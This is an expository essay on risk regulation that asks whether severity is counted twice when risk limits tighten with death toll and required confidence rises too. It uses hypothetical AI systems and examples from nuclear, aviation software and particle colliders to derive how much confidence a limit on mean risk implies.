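# Does AI risk policy count severity twice? Risk limits that tighten with harm and standards of evidence that rise with it

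## What are a risk limit and an evidentiary bar, and how does severity enter each?

Regulators of hazardous technologies often decide what to permit by comparing the yearly probability of an accident with a risk limit (L), the highest probability they will tolerate. Many regulators lower this limit as the severity of the accident (N) rises, usually measuring severity by the number of people one event would kill. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence also require regulators to be more confident that the probability is within the limit when the possible harm is worse. The confidence required is the evidentiary bar (C). Where both adjustments apply, severity makes approval harder in two ways, and it is not obvious that each adjustment is separately justified.

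Take an imaginary AI system that could, through misuse or a loss of control, cause an event that kills a million people. Before releasing it, the developer has to satisfy two rules:

- The probability of a million deaths must be below one in a million a year.
- The regulator must be 99.9% sure that it is.

The risk limit applies to the true risk (r), the actual yearly probability that this system would kill a million people if deployed as planned. Whether r is below one in a million doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The evidentiary bar applies to what people know about r. Nobody can measure r directly, so the developer's safety team can only offer an estimate and an argument for it. More testing might produce enough evidence to meet the bar without making the system any safer, and a good new safeguard might lower r even if the team can't prove that it did.

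Real limits often run the two together. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a risk threshold as a limit on *estimated* risk, since an estimate is all that a decision-maker has. A limit in that form carries an unstated evidentiary bar, namely whatever standard the estimate had to meet. (Most AI developers set thresholds for what a model can do and use them as a stand-in for limits on likelihood and severity, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).)

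### How the limit falls as deaths rise

Safety engineers summarise a hazard's range of accidents in an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, calculate F for each N by adding up the frequencies of all accidents with at least N deaths. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them is a tenfold increase.

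Suppose a chemical works could have three kinds of accident. One kills 10 people and has a yearly frequency of 50 in 100,000, another kills 100 with a frequency of 5 in 100,000, and the third kills 1,000 with a frequency of 2 in 100,000. The curve is then at 2 in 100,000 for 1,000 or more deaths, 7 in 100,000 for 100 or more, and 57 in 100,000 for 10 or more. It never rises from left to right, because an accident that kills 1,000 people also counts among those that kill at least 10.

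Whether a limit applies to each accident scenario or to their total can change which reactors pass. Jamali (2010), in *Use of risk measures in design and licensing of future reactors*, criticised an American proposal that compared each scenario separately with a limit. Under that proposal, a reactor with ten scenarios, each giving a radiation dose of 30 rem at 2 in a million a year, would pass, while a reactor with a single 30-rem scenario at 20 in a million a year would fail, though the total risk is the same. A cumulative curve adds the scenarios' frequencies, so it gives both reactors the same value of 20 in a million a year.

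A regulator sets a limit by drawing a criterion line on the same graph, and a hazard passes if its curve stays on or below the line everywhere. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial hazards, proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

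HSE gave that one point and referred readers elsewhere for ways of extending it to other death tolls. The simplest extension is a straight line with slope −1, on which tenfold deaths means a tenfold lower limit. Frequency times deaths is then the same all along the line, here 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01:

| Deaths in one event (N) | Limit on yearly frequency of N or more deaths | Expected deaths a year at the limit |
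|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |

The imaginary chemical works passes at 10 deaths and at 100. It fails at 1,000, where its frequency is twice the limit.

An expected 0.01 deaths a year means one death a century on average. The last column is exact only for a hazard whose accidents would all kill the same number of people. If a plant's curve followed the line all the way from 1 death to 1,000, its expected deaths would be 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 a year. A slope of −1 therefore keeps expected deaths only roughly constant.

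The limit for the AI system, a one-in-a-million chance per year of a million deaths, equals one expected death a year. That is a hundred times higher than HSE's line would be if extended that far. HSE warned that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI limit is lax. It shows that the height of a criterion line is a separate choice from its slope, which is where severity enters. At a slope of −1, the limit falls just enough to keep expected deaths constant as severity rises. A steeper slope would express disaster aversion, a wish to tighten the limit more than in proportion to severity.

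### Chance in the world and doubt about a probability

Both of the AI system's rules contain a probability, which makes them easy to confuse. "One in a million a year" is how often something happens, and "99.9% sure" is how confident someone is about that figure.

Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* illustrates them with a safety relief valve. The number of times the valve will operate before it fails is a matter of chance, which no amount of study removes, but more data will give a more precise estimate of its true failure rate. Similarly, in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000), the curve of flood frequencies represents natural variability and the error bounds around it represent imperfect knowledge.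 An F-N curve can also have error bounds, although a graph that plots only a single line doesn't show them.

Data from the NRC lecture show how much the band can matter. Explosive valves failed 3 times in 713 trials, and emergency diesel generators failed 214 times in 75,452. The raw failure rates are 0.42% and 0.28%. A standard Bayesian calculation gives a 90% range of roughly 0.15% to 1% for the valves and 0.25% to 0.32% for the generators. If the limit were 0.5%, both raw rates would be under it, but a regulator could be almost certain that the generators comply and only about 60% sure that the valves do.

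Whether an uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the question. In the NRC lecture's example, the growth of a crack in a weld depends on local conditions such as copper content. Those conditions are a matter of chance when the question is about a weld picked at random, but an inspector could in principle find them out for a particular weld. On a strictly subjective view of probability, all uncertainty is epistemic, so "true risk" is a modelling convention, though one analysts have found useful.

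### Mean risk, percentile and confidence

Suppose the safety team is 99% sure that its AI system's safeguards work as designed, in which case r is one in 100 million a year. The team gives a 1% chance that the safeguards have a flaw nobody has found, in which case r is one in 100,000 a year.

The mean risk is the average of these possible values of r, with each counted in proportion to how likely it is to be correct:

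0.99 × 1/100,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1.1 in 10 million a year.

That is about a ninth of the limit. Nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility to which the team gives only a 1% chance.

A percentile is the value that r has a stated probability of not exceeding. The 99th percentile here is one in 100 million, and the 99.9th percentile is one in 100,000. Confidence that r lies within the limit is 99%, since only the hidden flaw would put it outside. The system therefore fails the 99.9% rule, and one can say the same thing in terms of percentiles: the 99.9th percentile of r is ten times the limit. (Confidence in this sense is a degree of belief. In classical statistics a confidence level is something narrower, the share of repeated studies in which a given method of calculating bounds would capture the true value.)

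So this system would pass a test on mean risk and fail a test on confidence. The reverse can also happen. If the chance of a hidden flaw were 0.05%, but the flaw would raise r to 1 in 100, confidence would be 99.95% and the system would clear the bar. Yet its mean risk would be about five in a million, five times the limit. The system would pass because a confidence test measures the probability that r exceeds the limit, but not by how much.

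Someone who is unsure of the probability of a million deaths next year, but must state a single number, would state the mean of their distribution over its possible values. MacGillivray (2019) defends this view in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, arguing that for anyone who treats all uncertainty as probability, doubt about a probability becomes part of that probability. Assessors can still tell decision-makers how firm the number is, for example by saying how much they expect new data to change it. But on this view an evidentiary bar requires more than a low probability of disaster, and that requirement needs a separate justification.

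### How severity gets into the evidentiary bar

The usual reason for raising the evidentiary bar with severity is what philosophers of science call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never completely settles a hypothesis, so whoever accepts one should consider what follows if it is false, and should ask for more evidence when the consequences are worse.

Talbot Page gave the idea an economic form in 1978, in an analysis that the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* recounts. Page's advice was to weigh the cost of wrongly treating a substance as safe against the cost of wrongly treating it as dangerous, each multiplied by its probability. Applied to an approval, with c for the probability that the system is safe, A for the cost of wrongly approving it and B for the cost of wrongly refusing it, the rule is to approve only if

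(1 − c) × A < c × B, which is the same as c > A / (A + B).

If a wrong approval does 999 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the regulator should be more than 99.9% sure of safety before approving. If the wrong approval were ten times more harmful, that figure would rise to about 99.99%. Severity enters through A, the harm from a wrong approval. Page thought that many environmental hazards combine modest benefits with catastrophic harm, and that "at least a reasonable doubt" about their safety might be enough to justify regulation.

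MacGillivray rejects the argument from inductive risk as guidance for people who estimate risks, and holds that they should aim only at accuracy and leave consequences to be weighed in the decision. This criticism would apply to a safety team that raised its estimate because the stakes were high, but it doesn't apply directly to an evidentiary bar, because a bar on approvals is part of the decision.

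Regulators let severity affect how they treat evidence. When HSE assesses toxic substances, it uses safety factors that depend on both the quality of the data and the severity of the effect. For sites with major accident hazards, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* makes the extent of an operator's safety demonstration proportionate to the level of risk. Because risk combines severity with likelihood, a severe but very improbable accident would not automatically call for the most extensive demonstration.

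### The objection and the reply

If L already falls as N rises, raising C with N may penalise the same deaths again.

Suppose a smaller sister system could kill 100,000 people. On a slope −1 line, its limit is one in 100,000 a year, ten times higher than the AI system's. Suppose the possible values of its true risk are also ten times higher: a 99% chance that r is one in 10 million, and a 1% chance that r is one in 10,000. Both systems then have a mean risk of about a ninth of their limit, about 0.11 expected deaths a year, and 99% confidence that r lies within the limit. A mistaken approval would also do the same expected harm, because either system causes ten expected deaths a year if the hidden flaw exists. If the regulator requires 99% confidence for events that kill 100,000 people and 99.9% for events that kill a million, the sister system passes and the larger one fails. The objection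 is that the lower limit had already accounted for the larger death toll, and nothing else about the two cases differs.

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised the habit, in American cancer regulation, of choosing a cautious assumption at every stage of an estimate. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors set each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk, although each choice looked reasonable by itself. Nichols and Zeckhauser also insisted that measuring a risk and deciding what to do about it are separate activities, and that caution buried in the measurement hides a policy choice from the people responsible for policy. The objection about severity is similar, except that the compounding happens across the risk limit and the evidentiary bar rather than within an estimate.

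Analysts can easily mistake which kind of caution a formula contains. Since the mid-1970s they had ranked F-N curves with a measure of badness whose single parameter they took to control "risk aversion". Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, showed that the measure was disaster-averse but risk-neutral, and that uncertainty about accident frequencies did not affect it. Bedford's replacement has separate parameters for disaster aversion and risk aversion, so analysts can set each independently, but it leaves open whether to be strict on both for the same hazard.

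The reply to the objection is that a limit is useless if the estimate compared with it is unreliable. A limit of one in a million offers little protection when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable". Even for reactors, Jamali reports that analysts typically see no meaning in differences smaller than a factor of about ten. A slope −1 limit moves by a factor of ten when deaths rise tenfold. Jamali also imagines an applicant who calculates that a pipe break in a new kind of gas-cooled reactor falls on the acceptable side of a limit. A sceptic could cite the few years of operating experience, the high temperatures and the uncertain release of radioactive material to argue that the same accident belongs on the unacceptable side.

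Unreliable estimates do not by themselves favour a higher C, though. Jamali concluded that designers and regulators should stop using such numbers as pass marks, and Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and to use risk limits to help set them. The reply also applies equally to small and large accidents, so it supports having some evidentiary bar but does not yet explain why the bar should rise with N. The objection is incomplete too, because the example simply assumes equal confidence for the two sister systems. A real safety team may find 99% confidence much harder to reach when the limit is ten times lower.

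## Does a stricter limit by itself require stronger evidence?

The risk limit was one in a million a year for the larger imaginary AI system and one in 100,000 a year for the smaller. In both systems, a hidden flaw in the safeguards would raise the true risk to ten times the limit.

Suppose instead that the flaw would leave both systems equally dangerous, each with a one in 10,000 chance a year of causing its disaster. Nothing changes for the smaller system, because that was already its figure. The larger system now has a mean risk of

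0.99 × 1/100,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1.01 in a million a year,

which is just over its limit. The safety team is still 99% sure that the safeguards work, and the regulator has added no rule about confidence. But 99% is no longer enough.

### The bar inside a limit on mean risk

A safety argument supports a claimed risk (p). There is some doubt (x) about whether the argument is sound, and if it is unsound the true risk takes another value (q), usually a higher one. The mean risk is

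(1 − x)p + xq.

A regulator who limits mean risk approves the system if this sum is no more than L. In a strong application p is often so far below L that it makes no practical difference. Leaving it out gives xq ≤ L, which is the same as

x ≤ L/q.

Confidence in the argument is 1 − x, so it has to be at least

C = 1 − L/q.

For the larger AI system, L is one in a million and q is one in 10,000, so the bar is 99%. The team narrowly misses it because its claimed risk is small but not zero. If q is no higher than L, there is no bar, because the system would comply even if its safety argument were worthless.

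When p is too large to ignore, the exact condition is x ≤ (L − p)/(q − p). If q is ten times the limit, the required confidence is 90% when p is negligible and 94.7% when p is half the limit. If p equals L, the required confidence is 100%.

An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, and it can fail in many ways, some worse than others. The formula for mean risk allows for both if q is the average risk across all the ways the argument could fail.

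Requiring confidence of at least 1 − L/q is the same test as the limit on mean risk, so a regulator who includes doubt when calculating mean risk has already applied it. Requiring more confidence than this makes the decision stricter than the limit alone.

### The same bar from the costs of error

The bar also follows from weighing benefits against harms, without assuming a limit on mean risk. *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2015) discusses a simple example in which a regulator decides whether to license a nuclear plant. Society gains a if the plant works, a − c if it fails, and b if the regulator refuses the licence. A regulator who goes by expected value should license the plant if its probability of failure is below (a − b)/c.

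Write B for the net benefit of approval, a − b, and S for the harm of a disaster, c. The break-even probability is then

L = B/S.

If the benefit stays the same while the harm grows in proportion to deaths, this is a criterion line with a slope of −1.

A regulator can make two mistakes. Approving a system whose true risk is q brings a benefit of B and an expected harm of qS. Since S = B/L, the net loss is

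qS − B = B(q/L − 1).

Refusing a system whose true risk is negligible loses B. Putting these two costs into Talbot Page's rule gives a bar of

B(q/L − 1) / [B(q/L − 1) + B] = 1 − L/q.

The benefit cancels, and severity matters only through the ratio q/L.

In the original example, q is one in 100,000 for the larger AI system. Its limit of one in a million implies a yearly benefit worth one life, which a wrong refusal would lose. A wrong approval would cause ten expected deaths a year, a net loss of nine lives, so the bar is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. The smaller system also has ten expected deaths if its flaw exists, so its bar is 90% too. If the flaw instead gives the larger system a risk of one in 10,000, a wrong approval causes 100 expected deaths and the bar rises to 99/(99 + 1), or 99%.

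Under Page's rule, the loss from a wrong approval is the expected harm, qS, where q is the probability of the disaster if the safety argument fails and S is the death toll. A disaster ten times larger therefore makes a wrong approval ten times worse only if q stays the same.

Both derivations assume that the regulator cares about averages. Borgonovo and colleagues also describe a much more cautious criterion, which judges an option by the worst probability model that the decision-maker considers possible. Under that criterion, the regulator would have to be certain that q was not above the limit before allowing the system. A preference for this much caution does not follow from the limit, so it needs its own defence.

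### When the bar rises with severity

Whether the bar rises depends on what happens to q as the limit falls. On a slope −1 line, a thousandfold increase in deaths could take the limit from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10 million:

| Risk limit (L) | Bar if q is always 10 times L | Bar if q is always 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 99.99% |
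| 1 in 10,000,000 | 90% | 99.999% |

A stricter limit can by itself require more confidence about larger disasters, provided q, the risk if the argument fails, does not shrink as fast as the limit does. If q stays at 1 in 100 as the limit tightens, a regulator has to ask for more confidence to keep the mean risk within the limit. But if q is always ten times the limit, the regulator needs some other reason to ask for more confidence.

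A made-up industrial plant shows how each pattern could arise. The plant has a dangerous fault once a century on average, and an automatic shutdown system stops all but one in 1,000 of these faults. The claimed risk is therefore 1 in 100,000 a year. If the argument for the shutdown system is unsound and the system is useless, the risk is 1 in 100 a year. Meeting a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year requires about 99% confidence that the argument is sound.

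Now suppose the limit falls to 1 in 10 million. The engineers could rewrite the shutdown software and claim that it misses only one fault in a million. The claimed risk would then be 1 in 100 million, but if the software is useless, the risk is still 1 in 100, so the bar rises to about 99.999%. They could instead keep the existing software and add a simple mechanical device, independent of it, which everyone agrees will miss only one fault in 1,000. The claimed risk is again 1 in 100 million, but if the software is useless, the device limits the risk to 1 in 100,000, so the bar stays at about 99%.

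An analyst can make the same comparison on an F-N graph by drawing the criterion line and the curve that the hazard would have if its safety argument were unsound. The vertical gap between them at each death toll represents q/L. Wherever the curve is flatter than the line, the gap widens to the right and the required standard of evidence rises with severity.

Larger accidents usually need more things to go wrong, so q will often fall somewhat as deaths rise, and the bar then rises less. For example, if q falls in proportion to the square root of the limit, a limit 1,000 times lower comes with a q about 32 times lower. A bar that starts at 99% rises to 99.97%, instead of the 99.999% it would reach if q stayed the same. Disaster aversion raises the bar. If deaths rise tenfold and q falls tenfold, a line with slope −1 leaves the bar unchanged, but a line with slope −2 lowers the limit a hundredfold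 and raises a 90% bar to 99%.

Engineers already accept a qualitative version of this result. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) write that smaller risk targets imply more rigorous analysis, and that a target also indicates how trustworthy the evidence needs to be. Under the formula, however, a smaller target doesn't require stronger evidence if q falls along with it.

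Aviation software offers a more precise parallel. DO-178C, the industry's software standard, sets 26 assurance objectives for level D and 71 for level A, which has the most stringent failure requirements. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed that the additional work at stricter levels works by increasing certifiers' confidence in one fixed property, the absence of faults that could cause a serious failure. Software without such faults never fails in that way, so p is zero and the probability of failure is exactly xq.

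In their model, q also depends on the period that an approval covers. A fault that would cause a crash once in ten million flights is almost certain to cause one in a billion flights, roughly the number that all aircraft of one type might fly over their lifetime. The probability that it causes a crash in the first 10,000 flights is only about 0.1%. Rushby and colleagues therefore argue that certifiers can accept a new aircraft on evidence that would not justify confidence in its whole lifetime. At first, certifiers need enough confidence only for the first months and a small fleet, and each period without a failure then supports approval of the next.

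### Assuming the worst about q

An expert may be 99% sure of a safety claim and have no idea how bad things would be if it were wrong. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) works out what follows if the assessor then assumes the worst. The paper is about computer-based safety systems and measures risk as the probability that a system fails when a plant needs it. This is a probability per demand rather than per year, but the arithmetic is the same.

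The expert states a claim, that the failure probability is no higher than p, and a level of doubt, x. Many sets of beliefs fit those two numbers. The most pessimistic one puts the failure probability at exactly p if the claim is true and at 1 if it is false. With q = 1, the mean risk is

(1 − x)p + x = p + x − px.

The claim and the doubt are interchangeable in this expression, so each has to be smaller than the limit. To meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, the expert could be 99.9% sure that the system never fails, or 99.91% sure that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, confidence has to exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that experts would ever express that much confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

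They mention a milder assumption, that the expert is certainly not wrong by more than a factor of 100, though they thought it harder to defend. For a claim of 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000, q becomes 1 in 100 and the required confidence drops from 99.91% to about 91%. Because q is now 100 times the claim, the required confidence is still about 91% for a claim of 1 in a million and a limit of 1 in 100,000. So two assessors who agree on the claim and the limit could disagree about whether a stricter limit requires more confidence, depending on how wrong they think the expert could be.

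Bloomfield and colleagues noticed that engineers seem to expect more confidence when a system has a higher "safety integrity level", which is a band with a lower probability of failure. They also ran an experiment in which 12 experts judged a safety function from a nuclear research project. Three doubted it so strongly that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 1 in 100. Yet the mean of their beliefs was about 1 in 100, because a small chance of a much worse figure raised the average.

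The worst case becomes less plausible once a system has worked a few times. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, considered the bound from prior belief alone too conservative to be useful, and calculated how successful trials change it. Their example is an expert who is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000:

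| Trials without a failure | Worst-case mean probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |

A system that was certain to fail would have failed the first trial, so the evidence lowers q as well as x. After 50 successes, the worst remaining case is a system that fails about 2% of the time, and the expert's doubt has dropped from 1% to about 0.4%. This assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the testers would notice any failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends this approach by deriving worst-case probabilities that software will keep working without failure.

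Trials help much less when the limit is tiny. If p is negligible, n successful trials reduce the worst-case mean risk from x to roughly x/(2.7n). For a limit of one in a million, 50 successful trials lower the confidence the expert needs beforehand from 99.9999% to about 99.99%. If the limit applies to a yearly risk, each trial takes a year, so 50 trials take 50 years.

Sometimes a regulator can relax the limit on one component instead. Bishop and colleagues describe a case at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the 1990s. Its software-based protection system originally needed a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10,000, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the engineers could make a stronger claim for a simpler hardware backup. The regulators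 accepted the system on that basis, and tests after licensing supported the new figure with high confidence. But it was unclear how confident the regulators had needed to be.

### The safety of particle colliders

Nobody can run repeated trials of an event that would destroy the Earth, so assessors have to judge x and q in other ways. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the formula for mean risk to catastrophes of this size. Suppose a scientific report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion, assuming the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

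An even lower claimed risk would barely change the result. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the safety of collider experiments. If the claimed risk were that low, the mean risk would still be one in a million with the same values of x and q.

Some people feared that a collider could produce a black hole or a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists assessing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven answered the strangelet fear by pointing to cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions throughout the universe and have not destroyed the Moon or the visible stars. One analysis of this kind concluded that the probability of disaster was below two in a billion per year of operation.

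Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in that analysis. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, which is more than a million times larger than the bound.

The reasoning about RHIC did have a gap. Even if collisions could destroy planets, anyone considering the question would be on a planet that had survived so far, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. With the gap corrected, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The episode supports a fairly high value for x, since experts had missed a flaw in an important safety argument, but not a high value for q, because the corrected risk was lower than the original bound.

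For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, Ord and colleagues chose a limit of 1,000 expected deaths as an illustration. Divided by a world population of 6.5 billion, this gives an L of about 1.5 in 10 million for the operation of the collider. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were as low as 1 in 10,000, q would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument, and acknowledged that people have very little idea what q is. Putting different values into C = 1 − L/q shows how much depends on it:

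| Risk if the argument fails (q) | Confidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 (certain disaster) | 99.99998% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | none |

A physicist could reasonably favour the bottom of the table. Finding a mistake in a proof that strangelets are harmless does not make strangelets any more likely to exist, so q should be close to whatever probability of disaster seemed right before the proof. Ord and colleagues consider a related objection, that additional uncertainty could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it, and reply that when p is extremely low, practically any value of q will be higher. This is true, but it shows only that q exceeds p, and q has to be well above L to produce a demanding standard of evidence.

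They also respond to the worry that their reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They say that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. That seems right for pencils, but it doesn't settle how plausible a mechanism has to be before q is worth counting, which is what critics and defenders of the colliders disagreed about.

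A better safety argument can reduce q directly. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did this for black holes at the LHC in 2008, with three arguments. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay almost at once. If they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and any danger from charged black holes would already be evident from those produced by cosmic rays. If they neither decayed nor kept their charge, those able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The second and third arguments limit the danger if the first fails, much as the mechanical device does in the industrial plant.

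*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) focuses on the limit. Physicists had presented a bound of 2 in 100 million on the risk of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life as reassuring, but that bound is compatible with 120 expected deaths. The most conservative bound from a second group, led by Busza, is compatible with 60,000. That group had said that bounds of this order left a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew the statement after Kent's criticism. Kent argued that, to be consistent with existing radiation rules, the risk of catastrophe must be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. At that limit, with q at 1 in 1,000, doubt about the safety argument could not exceed one in a trillion. Nobody can be that confident in an argument with 30 steps, so a collider could comply only if physicists had good grounds for believing that q was minute.

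### Who supplies x and q?

The developer of a system normally prepares its safety argument, and so has both the best information about the argument's weaknesses and a reason to play them down. Independent experts may not do much better if they have nothing to base their numbers on. According to Kent, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly decided not to proceed with the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and said that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent could find no analysis that would yield such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

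Past errors give a rough idea of x. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. But an argument about particle physics or an AI system could be much more or less reliable than a typical biomedical paper.

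Rushby and colleagues suggest two ways to get figures for aviation software. Researchers could ask certifiers to estimate, out of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives, how many might ever fail because of a flaw the objectives should have caught. Or they could count how many systems in service have never failed. Only a very long track record can support more than moderate confidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 safety arguments are unsound, researchers would need about 300,000 comparable arguments with no failures.

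In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a review for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) found little evidence that any of 12 formal methods for calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. For nine of the methods, they constructed examples with implausible outputs.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, show how this can happen with a simple rule that multiplies together the confidence in each piece of evidence. Five pieces at 99% each give 95.1%, and deleting one of them *raises* the total to 96.1%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values of such results mean little and that their use is in comparing arguments. In August 2025 they stopped recommending this rule for general use. For each doubt that remains, they want the likelihood of having wrongly dismissed it, combined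 with its worst possible consequences, to fall below a threshold. (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies their categories of doubt to advanced AI.)

Evidence about q is even scarcer, because it concerns failures that the safety argument was supposed to exclude. Youngblood and Dezfuli point out that a risk model cannot list failure modes nobody has thought of, and that the first few flights of a new kind of launch vehicle have historically been relatively risky for this reason. This is some reason not to assume that q is tiny for a new technology, though it does not provide a value of q for any particular system.

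Because the evidence is thin, an assessor might choose a high q simply to be careful, and an even higher q when more lives are at stake. That would count severity twice, since L already reflects the death toll. Only reasons to think the disaster would be likely if the safety argument failed can justify a high q.

Several critics want to change who makes these judgements. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* warns that even a one in a million chance of error is far from negligible when the question is global catastrophe, and proposes a separate team to play devil's advocate. Ord and colleagues recommend much the same. Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before discussing any particular experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. These measures could make x and q less biased but would not make them precise. Youngblood and Dezfuli add that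 analysts often cannot justify any single probability distribution, and can then calculate only a range for the mean risk.

Assessors can sometimes decide whether to approve a system knowing only the ranges in which x and q lie. For the larger AI system, with its limit of one in a million, suppose they agree only that x is between 0.1% and 5% and that q is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The product xq could then be anything from 1 in 100 million to 5 in 100,000, so they can't tell whether the system meets the limit. To be sure of passing by reducing doubt alone, the developer would have to bring x down to 0.1%. If the developer instead added a safeguard that would keep q at or below 1 in 100,000 even if the main safety argument were wrong, xq would be at most 5 in 10 million, and the system would pass even with x at 5%.

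## How much stricter does a decision become when both are raised?

Suppose the possible death toll of a hazard rises tenfold. The regulator lowers the risk limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 and also raises the required confidence from 95% to 99.9%. The limit is now ten times lower and the permitted doubt is fifty times smaller. Approval could become 10, 23 or 76 times harder, depending on what kind of evidence the developer has and how the rule combines the two adjustments. Multiplying the two changes gives 500, which overstates the effect.

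### Trials without a failure

Take a shutdown system that engineers can test repeatedly, with the limit applying to its probability of failure each time a plant needs it. Before testing, the assessor treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n independent trials without a failure, the assessor's mean for the failure probability is

1/(n + 2),

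and the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is within the limit is

1 − (1 − L)ⁿ⁺¹.

For a small limit, the mean comes down to L after about 1/L trials. Confidence reaches 95% after about 3/L trials and 99.9% after about 6.9/L:

| Risk limit (L) | Trials for mean risk within L | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 |
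| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 69,000 |

With both adjustments, the developer needs 69,000 trials instead of 3,000, which is 23 times as many. The lower risk limit multiplies the number of trials by 10, while the higher standard of evidence multiplies it by only 2.3.

Raising the required confidence adds relatively few trials, because each successful trial multiplies the remaining doubt by the same fraction, 1 − L. Cutting the doubt to a tenth takes another 2.3/L trials, however small the doubt already is, so 99.99% confidence takes 9.2/L. Lowering the risk limit L adds more trials, since dividing L by ten multiplies the number needed by ten.

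In this setting, a regulator could replace the confidence requirement with a lower limit on mean risk and get the same decisions. Requiring 95% confidence has the same effect as dividing the limit on mean risk by three, and requiring 99.9% has the same effect as dividing it by 6.9. A developer who only just meets the original limit on mean risk can be about 63% confident that the true probability is within it.

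The higher bar does reject more bad systems, but it also rejects more good ones. The last two columns below give the chance that a system gets through the required trials without a failure:

| Standard | Trials | If the true probability is twice L | If the true probability is a tenth of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk within L | 1/L | 14% | 90% |
| 95% confidence | 3/L | 0.25% | 74% |
| 99.9% confidence | 6.9/L | 0.0001% | 50% |

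At 99.9% confidence, half of systems that are ten times safer than required would fail at least once during testing. A single failure doesn't have to end the application, because the developer can run more trials. With one failure, 95% confidence takes about 4.7/L trials in total and 99.9% takes about 9.2/L, so the higher confidence level requires about 1.9 times as many.

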